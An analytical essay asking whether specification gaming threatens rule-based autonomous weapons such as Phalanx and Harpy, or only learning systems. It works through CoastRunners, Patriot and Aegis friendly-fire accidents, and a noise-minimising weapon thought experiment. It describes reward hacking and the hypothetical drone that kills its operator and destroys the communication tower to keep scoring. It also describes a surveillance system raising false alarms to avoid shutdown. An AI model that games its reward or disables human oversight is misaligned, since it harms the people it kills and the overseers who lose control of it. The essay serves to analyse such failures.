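# Does specification gaming threaten rule-based weapons, or only learned ones?

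## What specification gaming is and how deployed autonomous weapons choose targets

Specification gaming is behaviour that meets a stated objective while defeating its purpose. The best-known cases come from AI systems trained to maximise a reward. Most autonomous weapons in service maximise no reward and fire according to rules that engineers wrote, so sceptics doubt that the problem affects them. Are the sceptics right, and what changes when a weapon has a component that searches or learns?

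*Specification gaming*, an article from the AI company DeepMind (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". One of its examples is a student who earns good marks on homework by copying someone else's answers. In another, designers wanted a robot arm to put a red block on top of a blue one, and they rewarded it according to the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which raised its bottom face without putting it on the blue block.

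The height of the bottom face was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted. The mismatch between the proxy and the designers' goal is a misspecification, and it existed before the arm moved. A fuller specification would also have required the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. Krakovna and colleagues point out that designers easily miss one such condition, because the assumptions that fail are mostly details nobody thought of. When the objective is a training reward, researchers usually call exploiting such a gap reward hacking.

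Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification, not the learning algorithm, which worked as intended. They add that a better algorithm can make the problem worse, since it may find an intricate solution that a weaker one would miss. Both algorithms are optimisers, meaning that they compare possible behaviours and keep those that score best. The sceptics' case largely depends on whether gaming requires an optimiser or only a gap in the specification.

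### The boat race

The standard example is a video game called CoastRunners, which OpenAI describes first-hand in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most players think the aim is to finish a boat race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players earn points by hitting targets laid out along the route, and progress around the course earns nothing directly. OpenAI's researchers assumed that a high score would go with racing well, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems.

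They then trained an agent by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which behaviour that earns more reward becomes more likely. The reward was the game's score. The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets and learned to turn in a large circle, timing each lap to hit the targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored higher than anyone could by completing the course normally, and on average 20 percent higher than human players.

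Krakovna and colleagues treat the case as a failure of reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it can learn before it ever reaches the goal. Shaping is harmless if the rewards are "potential-based". Each position *s* on the course is assigned a potential Φ(*s*), such as the distance already covered, and moving from *s* to *s*′ earns a reward of γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over a run of *T* steps the intermediate terms cancel, and the discounted total is γ<sup>*T*</sup>Φ(*s*<sub>*T*</sub>) − Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>). The positions in between don't affect this total, so a boat that returns to where it began gains nothing from the shaping rewards.

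The CoastRunners targets were worth points again each time they reappeared, so every lap of the lagoon added to the score. The highest-scoring policy (the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does) was to circle for as long as the game allowed.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Most discussions start from the definition in the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. It classes a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, the system can "select and engage targets" without further operator input. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, which a person can override.

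A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Many homing missiles that guide themselves to the target after launch count as semi-autonomous, provided that crews use them so that the seeker will probably detect only the chosen target. The directive does not apply to mines, unguided munitions or cyber weapons.

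The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, observes that these categories depend mainly on what the human operator does, not on how sophisticated the technology is. A radar-guided gun from 1980 can therefore belong to the same class as a drone with a neural network on board. The text may change, since according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the department 90 days to issue an update and required a review every year after that.

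### Phalanx: from radar contact to gunfire

Phalanx is a six-barrelled 20-millimetre gun with its own radars, and it serves as a warship's last defence against missiles. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it was first installed in 1980, aboard the aircraft carrier USS *Coral Sea*, and it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets, then checks whether they have been destroyed. All of these functions are automated because there is so little time to respond. A missile flying at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, covers ten nautical miles in about a minute and the last two in about twelve seconds.

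NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, describes the sequence in an article by a former sailor. A crew member first switches the system on and puts it in automatic mode. A search radar, turning 90 times a minute, picks up an object at about ten nautical miles, and the software begins to track it. The software then applies three tests:

1. Is the object getting closer? Phalanx discards anything outbound.
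2. Given its heading and speed, could it manoeuvre to hit the ship?
3. Does its speed lie between a set minimum and a set maximum? The operator can adjust both limits by hand.

The software classifies an object that passes all three as a threat and gives it a priority. A separate fire-control radar locks on at about five miles. The gun opens fire at about two miles, at 3,000 to 4,500 rounds a minute depending on the version. The fire-control radar tracks both the target and the outgoing projectiles, and the gun drives use the difference between them to move the stream of fire onto the target. Phalanx stops firing when the target vanishes from the radar, or when it abruptly changes speed and direction as its airframe breaks up. It then turns to the next threat, and can process up to six at once.

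The tests check only how the object moves. Phalanx cannot read the identification signal that friendly aircraft transmit, so no step in the sequence establishes what the object is or whose it is.

*Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, cites the same article but words the second test more narrowly, as whether the object will hit the ship if it stays on its predicted path. The two versions would treat a crossing aircraft differently, since an aircraft on course to miss the ship may still be able to turn towards it. Public sources don't show which version is closer to the code, and the parameters that set priorities are classified. The general design is common. Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defence systems, most of which identify threats by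 trajectory and velocity. A human supervises these systems and can abort an attack.

### Harpy: from launch to dive

Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a cross between a missile and a drone. Unlike Phalanx, which waits for something to approach a ship, Harpy flies to an area, circles in search of a target and dives into it. Israel developed it after its 1982 war in Lebanon to destroy air defence radars.

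Before launch, people decide where the weapon may attack, how long it may search and what category of target it may strike. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the weapon then flies to its area by satellite coordinates or along a programmed route, switches on a seeker that picks up radar emissions, and searches for transmitters. If it detects several, preset rules can determine which to attack first, and if the preferred kind is absent, it moves on to secondary targets. It then dives at the selected target. Most loitering munitions destroy themselves if they find no target. The original Harpy has no mode in which a human approves the attack, but later versions, the Harop and the Harpy NG, do.

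To do this, the weapon must store a library describing the signals that count as targets and compare what its seeker receives with it. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe such a library more fully for another weapon, the Norwegian Naval Strike Missile. Its operators turn photographs of ships into silhouettes and three-dimensional infrared models, and the missile compares images from its infrared camera with those models to identify a ship's class.

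*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis in Just Security, concludes that Harpy arguably meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. That seems right, because the operator chooses an area and a type of emitter, and the directive does not count a type of target as a specific target group. The weapon chooses which radar to attack.

### Five ways to produce a weapon's behaviour

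Phalanx and Harpy are rule-based weapons, which means they engage targets according to conditions that engineers wrote rather than anything learned from data. At least four other methods can produce all or part of a decision to engage, and a single weapon can combine several. The methods differ in what is optimised and when.

Engineers improve written rules at design time, through trial and revision. According to NavWeaps, the US Navy spent a year from November 1983 testing Phalanx aboard a former destroyer against all kinds of targets, some with live warheads, and the manufacturer built the lessons into the next version. Once the weapon is at sea, its software applies the finished rules to each radar track and improves only its aim during an engagement.

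A solver is a program that finds the option that scores best on a numerical objective within a set of constraints. An air defence solver might divide interceptors among incoming missiles to minimise the expected damage from those that get through. This is run-time optimisation, meaning that the search happens during use, afresh for each situation. Boulanin and Verbruggen report functions of this general kind in missiles. Dual-Mode Brimstone missiles fired in a salvo can coordinate so that several do not hit the same vehicle, and the Naval Strike Missile can select its point of impact on a ship. The word "optimise" in such descriptions may mean anything from applying a fixed formula to running a real search.

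A trained classifier is a model that labels what an image or signal shows. Developers train it on labelled examples, adjusting its internal numbers to maximise its accuracy on those examples or a closely related measure. They normally stop training before the weapon enters service. In use, the classifier labels each input and does not compare courses of action. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen still called machine learning in weapons experimental. According to Just Security, by June 2025 Ukraine was striking Russian airfields with quadcopters whose onboard computer vision could identify and prioritise targets, though operators still selected the final target groups on their screens.

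Reinforcement learning, the method behind the boat race, trains a policy for acting to maximise the expected sum of discounted rewards, E[Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup>*r*<sub>*t*</sub>], where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> is the reward at step *t* and γ is the discount factor. Engineers would normally train a weapon's policy in a simulator, then freeze it and install it. The optimisation is over by the time the weapon flies, but it has already selected whole patterns of behaviour for their score. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, gives an example of what such selection can favour: a cleaning robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter might hide things in the wrong cupboards.

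Foundation models, such as language models, are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. Optimisation happens at more than one stage. Developers first train the model to reproduce patterns in vast amounts of internet data. Then, as Dharna and colleagues describe, they use reinforcement learning to teach it particular skills such as mathematics and coding. At run time, a user adds a further objective in ordinary words, and the model may draft and compare several plans before choosing one. Just Security cites the company Scale AI, which uses "agentic warfare" to describe systems in which AI agents would plan, test and carry out multi-step actions and propose courses of action to commanders.

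## The argument that weapons with fixed rules cannot game their objectives

The sceptics' case comes down to three steps:

1. Gaming an objective requires a score and a process that selects behaviour by that score.
2. The autonomous weapons that armed forces have deployed contain neither.
3. So when these weapons fail, the cause is an error of design or use, and not gaming.

This version of the argument is a reconstruction. Several writers hold parts of it, mainly the claim about deployed weapons, but they were usually arguing about something else.

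Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, made a version of this argument in March 2026. He told Jordan Schneider, in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, and that these often use "essentially deterministic, good old-fashioned AI". A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. "Good old-fashioned AI" means programs built from explicit symbols and rules.

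Breaking Defense's *Ethical Terminators, or how DoD learned to stop worrying and love AI* (2023) describes the American air defence systems Patriot and Aegis as "straightforward, deterministic IF-THEN codes" of a kind that goes back to punch cards. In the article, Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, recalls that the HAWK anti-aircraft unit he operated in 1973 had a switch marked "automatic". In that mode the system needed data on an aircraft's direction, speed and altitude, and on whether it was sending a friendly identification signal.

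The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quoted the IF-THEN line in an April 2026 paper. It added that the behaviour of such systems is "in principle, fully specifiable", because engineers can trace why a given input produced a given output. ARI accepts that these systems have caused tragic accidents, but holds that people could follow the logic afterwards. That is close to the sceptics' conclusion, although ARI never says that every accident was an error of design or use. ARI also had a different purpose, which was to argue for legal limits on weapons that use machine learning. Similarly, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns only about autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions.

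Federico Borsari of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) states the argument most strongly, writing that automatic weapons, such as mines and traditional homing missiles, "cannot in any way deviate from their intended purpose". Borsari considers Harpy predictable too, because it cannot learn or change the rules people set for it beforehand.

This goes too far, because a weapon can follow its program exactly and still do something its user never intended. In Horowitz's example, a pilot fires a radar-homing missile at what seems to be a legitimate target. After some distance the missile switches on its seeker, finds a radar and destroys it, but the radar might be on top of a school or a hospital. Borsari does concede that Harpy could cause collateral damage.

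### What "deterministic" leaves open

Horowitz, ARI and Breaking Defense say that older weapons are deterministic or follow written rules. But the sceptics' argument depends on the weapons having no score and no process that selects by it. A deterministic program can still be an optimiser. For example, a chess program can examine a million continuations, play the one with the highest score, and choose the same move every time it meets the same position. The same can be true of a solver that assigns interceptors to incoming missiles.

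Calling a system deterministic does not settle whether it was learned. In the same interview, Horowitz describes "a deterministic algorithm" trained on images of something specific, such as Russian tanks. A loitering munition carries the algorithm to an area, checks one image after another, and attacks when the algorithm reports a Russian tank. After training, the algorithm may well give the same label to the same image every time, but optimisation still produced it.

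The IF-THEN description is better evidence for the sceptics, since a list of conditions does not compare alternative courses of action. It fits public descriptions of Harpy. It also fits most of Phalanx, though Phalanx ranks threats by priority, and picking the top-ranked threat is at least a basic form of selection. For Patriot and Aegis, Breaking Defense describes large and partly secret software in only one line. It is therefore plausible that some well-known weapons contain no optimiser, but this is unproven for deployed weapons in general.

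The conclusion has a different weakness, which is that calling a failure an error of design or use does not rule out gaming. The reward in OpenAI's boat race was an error of design, and the agent gamed it. Breaking Defense blames two accidents in 2003, in which Patriot batteries killed friendly aircrew, on someone mistakenly switching the batteries to automatic mode. If that is right, the accidents were errors of use. The sceptics still need to show that no process in the weapon, or in its development, searched out the error and favoured it.

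### Does gaming need an optimiser?

On a broad reading, the definition from Krakovna and colleagues covers any behaviour that follows the letter of an instruction without achieving its purpose. It mentions neither a score nor a search.

One of their illustrations, the myth of King Midas, fits this reading. Midas asks that anything he touches turn to gold, and then his food and drink turn to gold too. The magic works like an IF-THEN rule, turning whatever he touches to gold without comparing different ways of granting the wish. If this counts as gaming, so does the missile that hits a radar on a hospital roof, and the sceptics' argument fails at its first step.

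The student who copies homework is a different case, because a score explains the behaviour. The student could do the work or copy it, and copying earns the marks with less effort. If the teacher stopped giving marks for homework, the student would have no reason to copy.

Technical writers mostly have cases like the student in mind, so they read "specification gaming" narrowly. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses reward hacking in agents trained on a reward, such as a drone that earns points for coverage by hovering near users while dangerously draining its battery. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety: Specification in Machine Learning*, a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, also presents specification gaming as a machine learning problem.

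The textbook also reports a formal definition, on which a reward function is hackable if optimising it can decrease the true reward. Let *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) be the score that a policy π can expect, and let *J*<sub>true</sub>(π) measure how well the policy serves its purpose. The proxy is hackable if the available policies include some π and π′ such that

*J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π′) > *J*<sub>proxy</sub>(π) and *J*<sub>true</sub>(π′) < *J*<sub>true</sub>(π).

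The formal definition of gaming requires an optimiser to move from one policy to another that scores higher but makes matters worse. A finished rule-based weapon has only one policy, because its code fixes what it will do for every input. Its engineers did have alternative policies while they were writing and testing the rules, and the definition could apply to those.

A sceptic who insists on the narrow reading wins only by definition. The wide reading has some merit, because people in the hospital suffer the same harm whether or not an optimiser was involved, but it covers far too much. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about an influential definition of AI, on which an AI system does the right thing as its objective defines it. The paper points out that a toaster also does the right thing when it toasts bread properly. On the wide reading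 of gaming, a toaster that burns a thin slice because someone set the dial to three minutes would be gaming its specification.

The better reason to keep the readings separate is that a fixed rule with a gap and an optimiser with a gap in its objective fail in different ways and need different remedies. Misspecification is the right name for the gap in both cases. Gaming is narrower and occurs only when a selection process favours behaviour that exploits the gap.

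### One scenario, built two ways

Colijn and Podar (2025) take the opposite view to the sceptics. Their white paper for the advocacy group Encode Justice, *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, lists reward hacking and specification gaming among the risks of autonomous weapons, without exempting any kind of weapon. They write that "AI systems can exploit reward structures", and they doubt that rigorous testing can find every loophole.

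The disagreement is smaller than it looks because Colijn and Podar assume that autonomous weapons can deliver their promised gains in precision only through machine learning. Phalanx and Harpy do not fit that assumption, so the paper's argument barely applies to them. Colijn and Podar's claim that reward hacking affects autonomous weapons as a class is too broad even for learning systems. They distinguish learning from labelled examples, learning from unlabelled data, and reinforcement learning, and by their account only reinforcement learning relies on feedback about the system's actions.

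Wood and colleagues survey military uses of AI and conclude that critiques of one type of system will not always transfer to another. Among intelligence tools, for example, Clearview AI's facial recognition software raises worries about bias connected with how people look. Those worries hardly arise with Primer's software, which transcribes and summarises intercepted speech, but it could flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Among weapons, they expect the problems of a drone that guides itself over the last stretch to its target to be mostly matters of reliability, predictability and mistaken targets. Deep reinforcement learning could also produce strategies that no human would have considered.

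Armed forces sometimes want AI systems to find exploits. Wood and colleagues describe Gamebreaker, a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched in 2020, in which AI systems looked for imbalances and exploitable rules in commercial war games. But "will not always transfer" is a reason to check each case, and it doesn't tell us whether the worry about gaming applies to fixed rules. To find out, we have to look at how gaming happens.

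In Colijn and Podar's main example of reward hacking, a system has to reduce enemy presence in a conflict zone by minimising the sound of gunfire it detects. It starts to attack any source of loud noise, including construction sites and celebratory fireworks. They explain that the system equated less noise with suppressing the enemy. They don't say how the system produces its behaviour, and the example works out differently depending on how it does.

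Suppose first that the weapon follows a fixed rule to fire at the source of any bang its microphones pick up above a certain loudness inside the permitted area. A family sets off fireworks at a wedding, the bangs exceed the threshold, and the weapon fires. This terrible failure comes from a misspecified rule, since loudness was a poor proxy for enemy fire. But the weapon did not attack in order to lower the noise reading. It keeps no record of whether its attacks make the area quieter, and it would fire in the same way if they made the area louder.

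The weapon can also fail in only two ways, by attacking something loud that is not an enemy or by failing to attack a quiet enemy. An engineer who reads the log can see which condition caused an attack and add another, perhaps a check on how the pitch of the sound changes. A nail gun may still sound enough like a rifle to trigger an attack. But if the check works, fireworks will no longer trigger one, and the weapon has no process that searches for a way around the check.

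Now suppose that the system contains an optimiser that looks for the course of action with the lowest expected noise reading over the coming week. Attacking the fireworks might still come out well. So might several things that the fixed rule could never produce:

- It could destroy a warehouse of fireworks the day before a festival, although the warehouse is silent.
- It could move to a valley where its microphones hear less.
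- It could point the microphones away from the fighting, or damage them.
- It could hold its fire altogether, if its own shots count towards the reading.

All of these lower the reading without suppressing the enemy. Some are deadly, and others only make the weapon useless. If engineers forbid attacks on fireworks, the optimiser selects whatever now scores best, which may be another loophole.

The more behaviours a system tries, the more likely it is to end up with a loophole. Suppose that one in a thousand of the behaviours open to it is a loophole, and that every loophole gives a lower reading than any legitimate behaviour. A process that tries *n* behaviours at random and keeps the one with the lowest reading will end up with a loophole with probability 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That is 0.1 percent for a single try, 63 percent for a thousand tries, and more than 99.9 percent for ten thousand.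 These figures are only illustrative, because real searches are not random and real loopholes don't always give the lowest reading. The fixed rule has nothing that corresponds to *n*, and how often it fails depends on how often people set off fireworks near it.

The difference also depends on what the optimiser can do. If its only choice is whether to fire at a sound the microphones have already located, it cannot move, disable a sensor or strike a silent warehouse, so its failures will be much more like those of the fixed rule. A short list of permitted actions is therefore a safeguard, though the system could still fire at the fireworks.

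### The drone that killed its operator

The best-known story of a weapon gaming its objective describes an event that never happened. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told it at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* reproduces the society's account. In the story, an AI-enabled drone had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites in a simulation, and a human made the final decision on each attack. Because the drone earned points for destroying sites and the operator sometimes refused permission, it killed the operator.

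Its trainers then taught the drone that it would lose points for killing the operator. According to Hamilton, it responded by destroying the communication tower that the operator used to stop its attacks.

The society corrected its account on June 2, PolitiFact reported. Hamilton said that he had misspoken and that the story was a hypothetical "thought experiment" from outside the military. He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, real or simulated, but he still called the outcome plausible. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that such a simulation had taken place.

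As an observation, then, the story is worth nothing. It can still serve as an example, because we can ask what would have to be true for it to happen. A real weapon would need at least these features:

1. *Points for kills.* The reward has to count destroyed missile sites, including sites that the operator has told the drone to spare. If forbidden kills earned nothing, removing the operator would bring no gain.
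2. *Repeated trials.* In some simulated missions the drone has to hit the operator, perhaps by chance, and then score more than usual. This must happen often enough for training to reinforce it. A drone that plans ahead could do without the trials, but only if its model of the world predicted that the operator's death would end the refusals.
3. *An action set that includes the operator.* The simulation has to represent the operator and the tower as things that a missile can destroy, and the software has to let the drone fire at them without permission.
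4. *Silence that counts as consent.* The drone must be able to attack unless someone stops it. If it needed a positive order for every shot, a dead operator could not give one, and the drone would score nothing more.

Suppose the drone finds ten sites, each worth one point, and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. An obedient drone scores seven points. A drone that kills the operator and then destroys every site scores ten, minus whatever penalty *c* the trainers have set for killing the operator, so it outscores the obedient drone if *c* is less than three. A penalty of five removes that advantage, but it doesn't apply to the tower, so a drone can still score ten by destroying the tower and then every site.

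The War Zone reasonably asked why the drone would lose points for attacking friendly forces when its designers could have made such attacks impossible. A geofence, which blocks weapons release in a set area, would prevent the drone from attacking an operator inside that area. But it wouldn't correct the reward, and a drone that could fly out of radio range might still do so to avoid receiving the order to stop.

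Specialists were doubtful from the start. Jack Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop, in *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga*, that he did not think it could have happened as described. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said that reinforcement-learning agents do surprise people, but rarely because they reach a higher understanding and turn on their controllers. More often, he said, they take directions literally or find hacks in their reward. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it would never lose.

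Scharre's point makes the story less dramatic and easier to take seriously. Training by trial and error can teach a system to kill its operator if missions in which the operator dies tend to score higher. The system need not have "started realizing" that the operator stood in its way, as Hamilton said it did.

Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that such behaviour in a simulation would be a reason to fix the weapon rather than abandon the project, since testing exists to find such faults. A drone that fired on its operator would not pass the Pentagon's review. Wood also remarks that critics of autonomous weapons commonly object to systems that might act unpredictably or fail to tell legitimate targets from protected ones, and not to tested platforms such as Phalanx. This defence of testing seems sound, but the tower example shows that a fix can create the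 next fault, so testers would need to repeat their search after every change to the reward.

The story has almost no bearing on rule-based weapons. Phalanx earns no points for kills and does not change its rules after an engagement. A fault in those rules could endanger friendly forces, but the weapon would not have learned to harm them for a higher score.

### A test in three parts

The narrow reading gives a test for any weapon or weapon component. Gaming requires all three of the following.

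The system needs a score, meaning a quantity or ranking by which some behaviours count as better than others. It may be a training reward, a solver's numerical objective, or a task described in words. Thresholds such as Phalanx's speed limits are not scores in this sense, because they sort radar tracks into those that pass and those that fail without ranking the actions Phalanx could take.

A process must also select behaviour by that score, either before the weapon enters service or during use. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) draws this distinction for language models, separating those that learn to exploit a faulty reward in training from those that exploit flaws in their task specification after deployment. It notes that the first may often cause the second. Ruling out specification gaming in a weapon that has stopped learning therefore requires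 checking what behaviour its training favoured and whether it still searches for high-scoring actions.

Finally, specification gaming requires an available behaviour that raises the score while defeating the purpose. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that most practical reward functions are hackable to some degree, which suggests that such behaviours are common wherever a system has many options. A weapon with few options may have no such behaviour. Either way, nobody can tell whether a high score means the system served its purpose unless someone has stated that purpose separately from the score.

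An investigator can check whether a failure was gaming by asking what would have happened under a different score. If OpenAI's boat-racing agent were retrained without points for reappearing targets, it would gain nothing by circling the lagoon. The wedding fireworks would still trigger the fixed rule, because no score led to that attack.

The test also applies to three other scenarios from Colijn and Podar. In one, a drone instructed to "neutralize high-value targets" attacks a target in a crowded marketplace without considering the civilians there. As described, this is misspecification, because the instruction leaves out civilians. A fixed rule that matched targets against a list could fail in the same way.

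In another scenario, a weapon that adapts during a conflict learns to attack logistics, then civilian bridges and power plants. That would be gaming if the weapon learned from some measure of damage to the enemy and its commanders wanted civilian infrastructure left alone. The scenario also requires a weapon that keeps learning in the field, and CEPA's Borsari found no evidence of fully autonomous weapons of that kind on the battlefield.

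In the remaining scenario, a surveillance system raises false alarms to avoid being shut down for underperformance. Colijn and Podar present this as deception, which would require the system to behave differently outside testing. A much simpler system could produce the same false alarms. If developers rewarded a detector for every enemy position it found and forgot to penalise mistakes, training would favour a detector that reported enemies everywhere.

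## How fixed rules fail by accident and by enemy deception

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. In the first case, the software did what its engineers had programmed it to do. Breaking Defense blamed both accidents on someone mistakenly switching the batteries to automatic mode, but investigators reached different conclusions.

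### The Tornado

Patriot is a ground-based system that fires missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. Its radar tracks objects, and its software sorts them into categories and displays each one as a symbol on a screen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must authorise each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had more than 35 years' experience with Patriot and similar systems.

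One of the software's categories is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions and so threatens the battery itself. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry's findings, the software's rule for this category checked an object's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answered an electronic challenge called IFF (identification friend or foe). The criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide.

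On the night of 22 March a British Tornado was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. As the pilot began to descend towards the air base, the aircraft's flight profile came within the criteria. The Tornado also did not answer the IFF challenge. The board concluded that its transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the system misclassified a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them. They sent the IFF challenge and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as their rules of engagement allowed. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

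The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they depended on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. They also lacked the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but had given them little practice in spotting false alarms.

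US Central Command blamed the misidentification on the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that a reply to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the attack, but it also named the classification criteria as a cause. The board's view is more convincing because transponders sometimes fail, and the rest of the rule then has to distinguish a friendly aircraft from a missile.

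Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of 28 air defence systems, point out that a very precise target profile makes a system more likely to miss a real missile that flies a little slower or at a different angle. The board still thought Patriot's criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, quotes the analyst Paul Scharre as saying that operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody had corrected the fault or included it in operators' training.

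Bode and Watts say that Patriot's algorithm "was trained on a data set" that was not specific enough. If that were literally true, the accident would be evidence about learned classifiers, not fixed rules. But they cite the British summary, which refers to criteria "programmed into the Patriot computer", so "trained" is probably loose wording.

### The second shootdown

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders apparently wanted targets checked again before any launch. According to Hawley, they had units put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Patriot could then classify a target and prepare to attack it, but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

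On 2 April the system reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding explains that when Patriot radars operated close together and followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce "ghost tracks" that looked like ballistic missiles. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for an attack. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

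The interceptor switched on its own seeker as it approached the ballistic missile's expected position. No ballistic missile was there, but the seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command gave a different account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the F/A-18 for a missile, and each site's report made the others more confident. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In this version the command centre meant to fire, whereas in Hawley's the director did not realise that the order would cause a launch.

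There is not enough public evidence to tell which account is right. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of these incidents. Hawley's account is more detailed and, unlike Central Command's summary, explains where the false track came from. In either case, the second battery's report was weak confirmation, because two batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

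If Hawley is right, the corrective measure failed because it did not address the causes of false tracks and added a step whose effect the director misunderstood or forgot. The Air Force then stopped letting Patriot units fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar incidents still happened in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events did not follow the script.

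### Separating the rule's failures from the operators'

A competent crew with the same information would probably also have fired on the Tornado. The screen showed a missile, the IFF check seemed to confirm it, and the crew had only a minute to find other evidence. A human approved the launch, but the error was in the rule and the arrangements around it. Blame in the F/A-18 case is more mixed, because the system produced a false track and, on Hawley's account, a person then gave an order without realising what it would do.

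A Phalanx accident in the 1991 Gulf War is a clearer failure of a rule. The Pentagon's *Depleted Uranium in the Gulf (II)* (2000) covers it because Phalanx fired depleted uranium rounds. As an Iraqi anti-ship missile approached, the battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff, a cloud of metallic strips that reflects radar and draws missiles away. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff without an operator choosing the target. Four rounds hit the *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt. Chaff soon slows to a drift, so it is not obvious how it passed a minimum-speed test, but the Phalanx still treated a friendly ship's decoy as a target.

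The best-known accident involving Aegis, the US Navy's shipboard air defence system, happened in July 1988, when the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. Ding reports that the crew said the aircraft was descending, although Aegis had given them accurate data showing that it was climbing. The display did not show how fast altitude was changing, so operators had to work it out by comparing readings taken at different times. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued strongly in the 1970s for an indicator showing the rate of change.

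A fixed rule may have contributed as well. On one reconstruction, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number to match one that another ship had entered. By the time the crew asked about the old number, the computer had reassigned it to a US aircraft that was descending to land on a carrier hundreds of kilometres away. If this is right, the renumbering rule led the crew to accurate data about the wrong aircraft, and they did not simply misread the screen.

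In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 in the Red Sea and narrowly missed another, the most recent case with a detailed public investigation. Both were returning to their carrier a few hours after the first American strikes of that deployment on the Houthis, who had answered with drones and anti-ship missiles. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the ship's IFF system malfunctioned, a helicopter landing reduced its radar coverage, and the watch was changing over. The watch team did not understand when the strike aircraft would leave and return.

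The Washington Times (2025) adds that the new watch did not know about the IFF fault, so the jets appeared as unknown aircraft, despite several other signs that they were friendly. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the investigation found the accident entirely avoidable. This was mainly a failure of people and equipment, because better-informed operators could have recognised the aircraft. But as in the Tornado case, a broken IFF link made friendly aircraft look suspicious.

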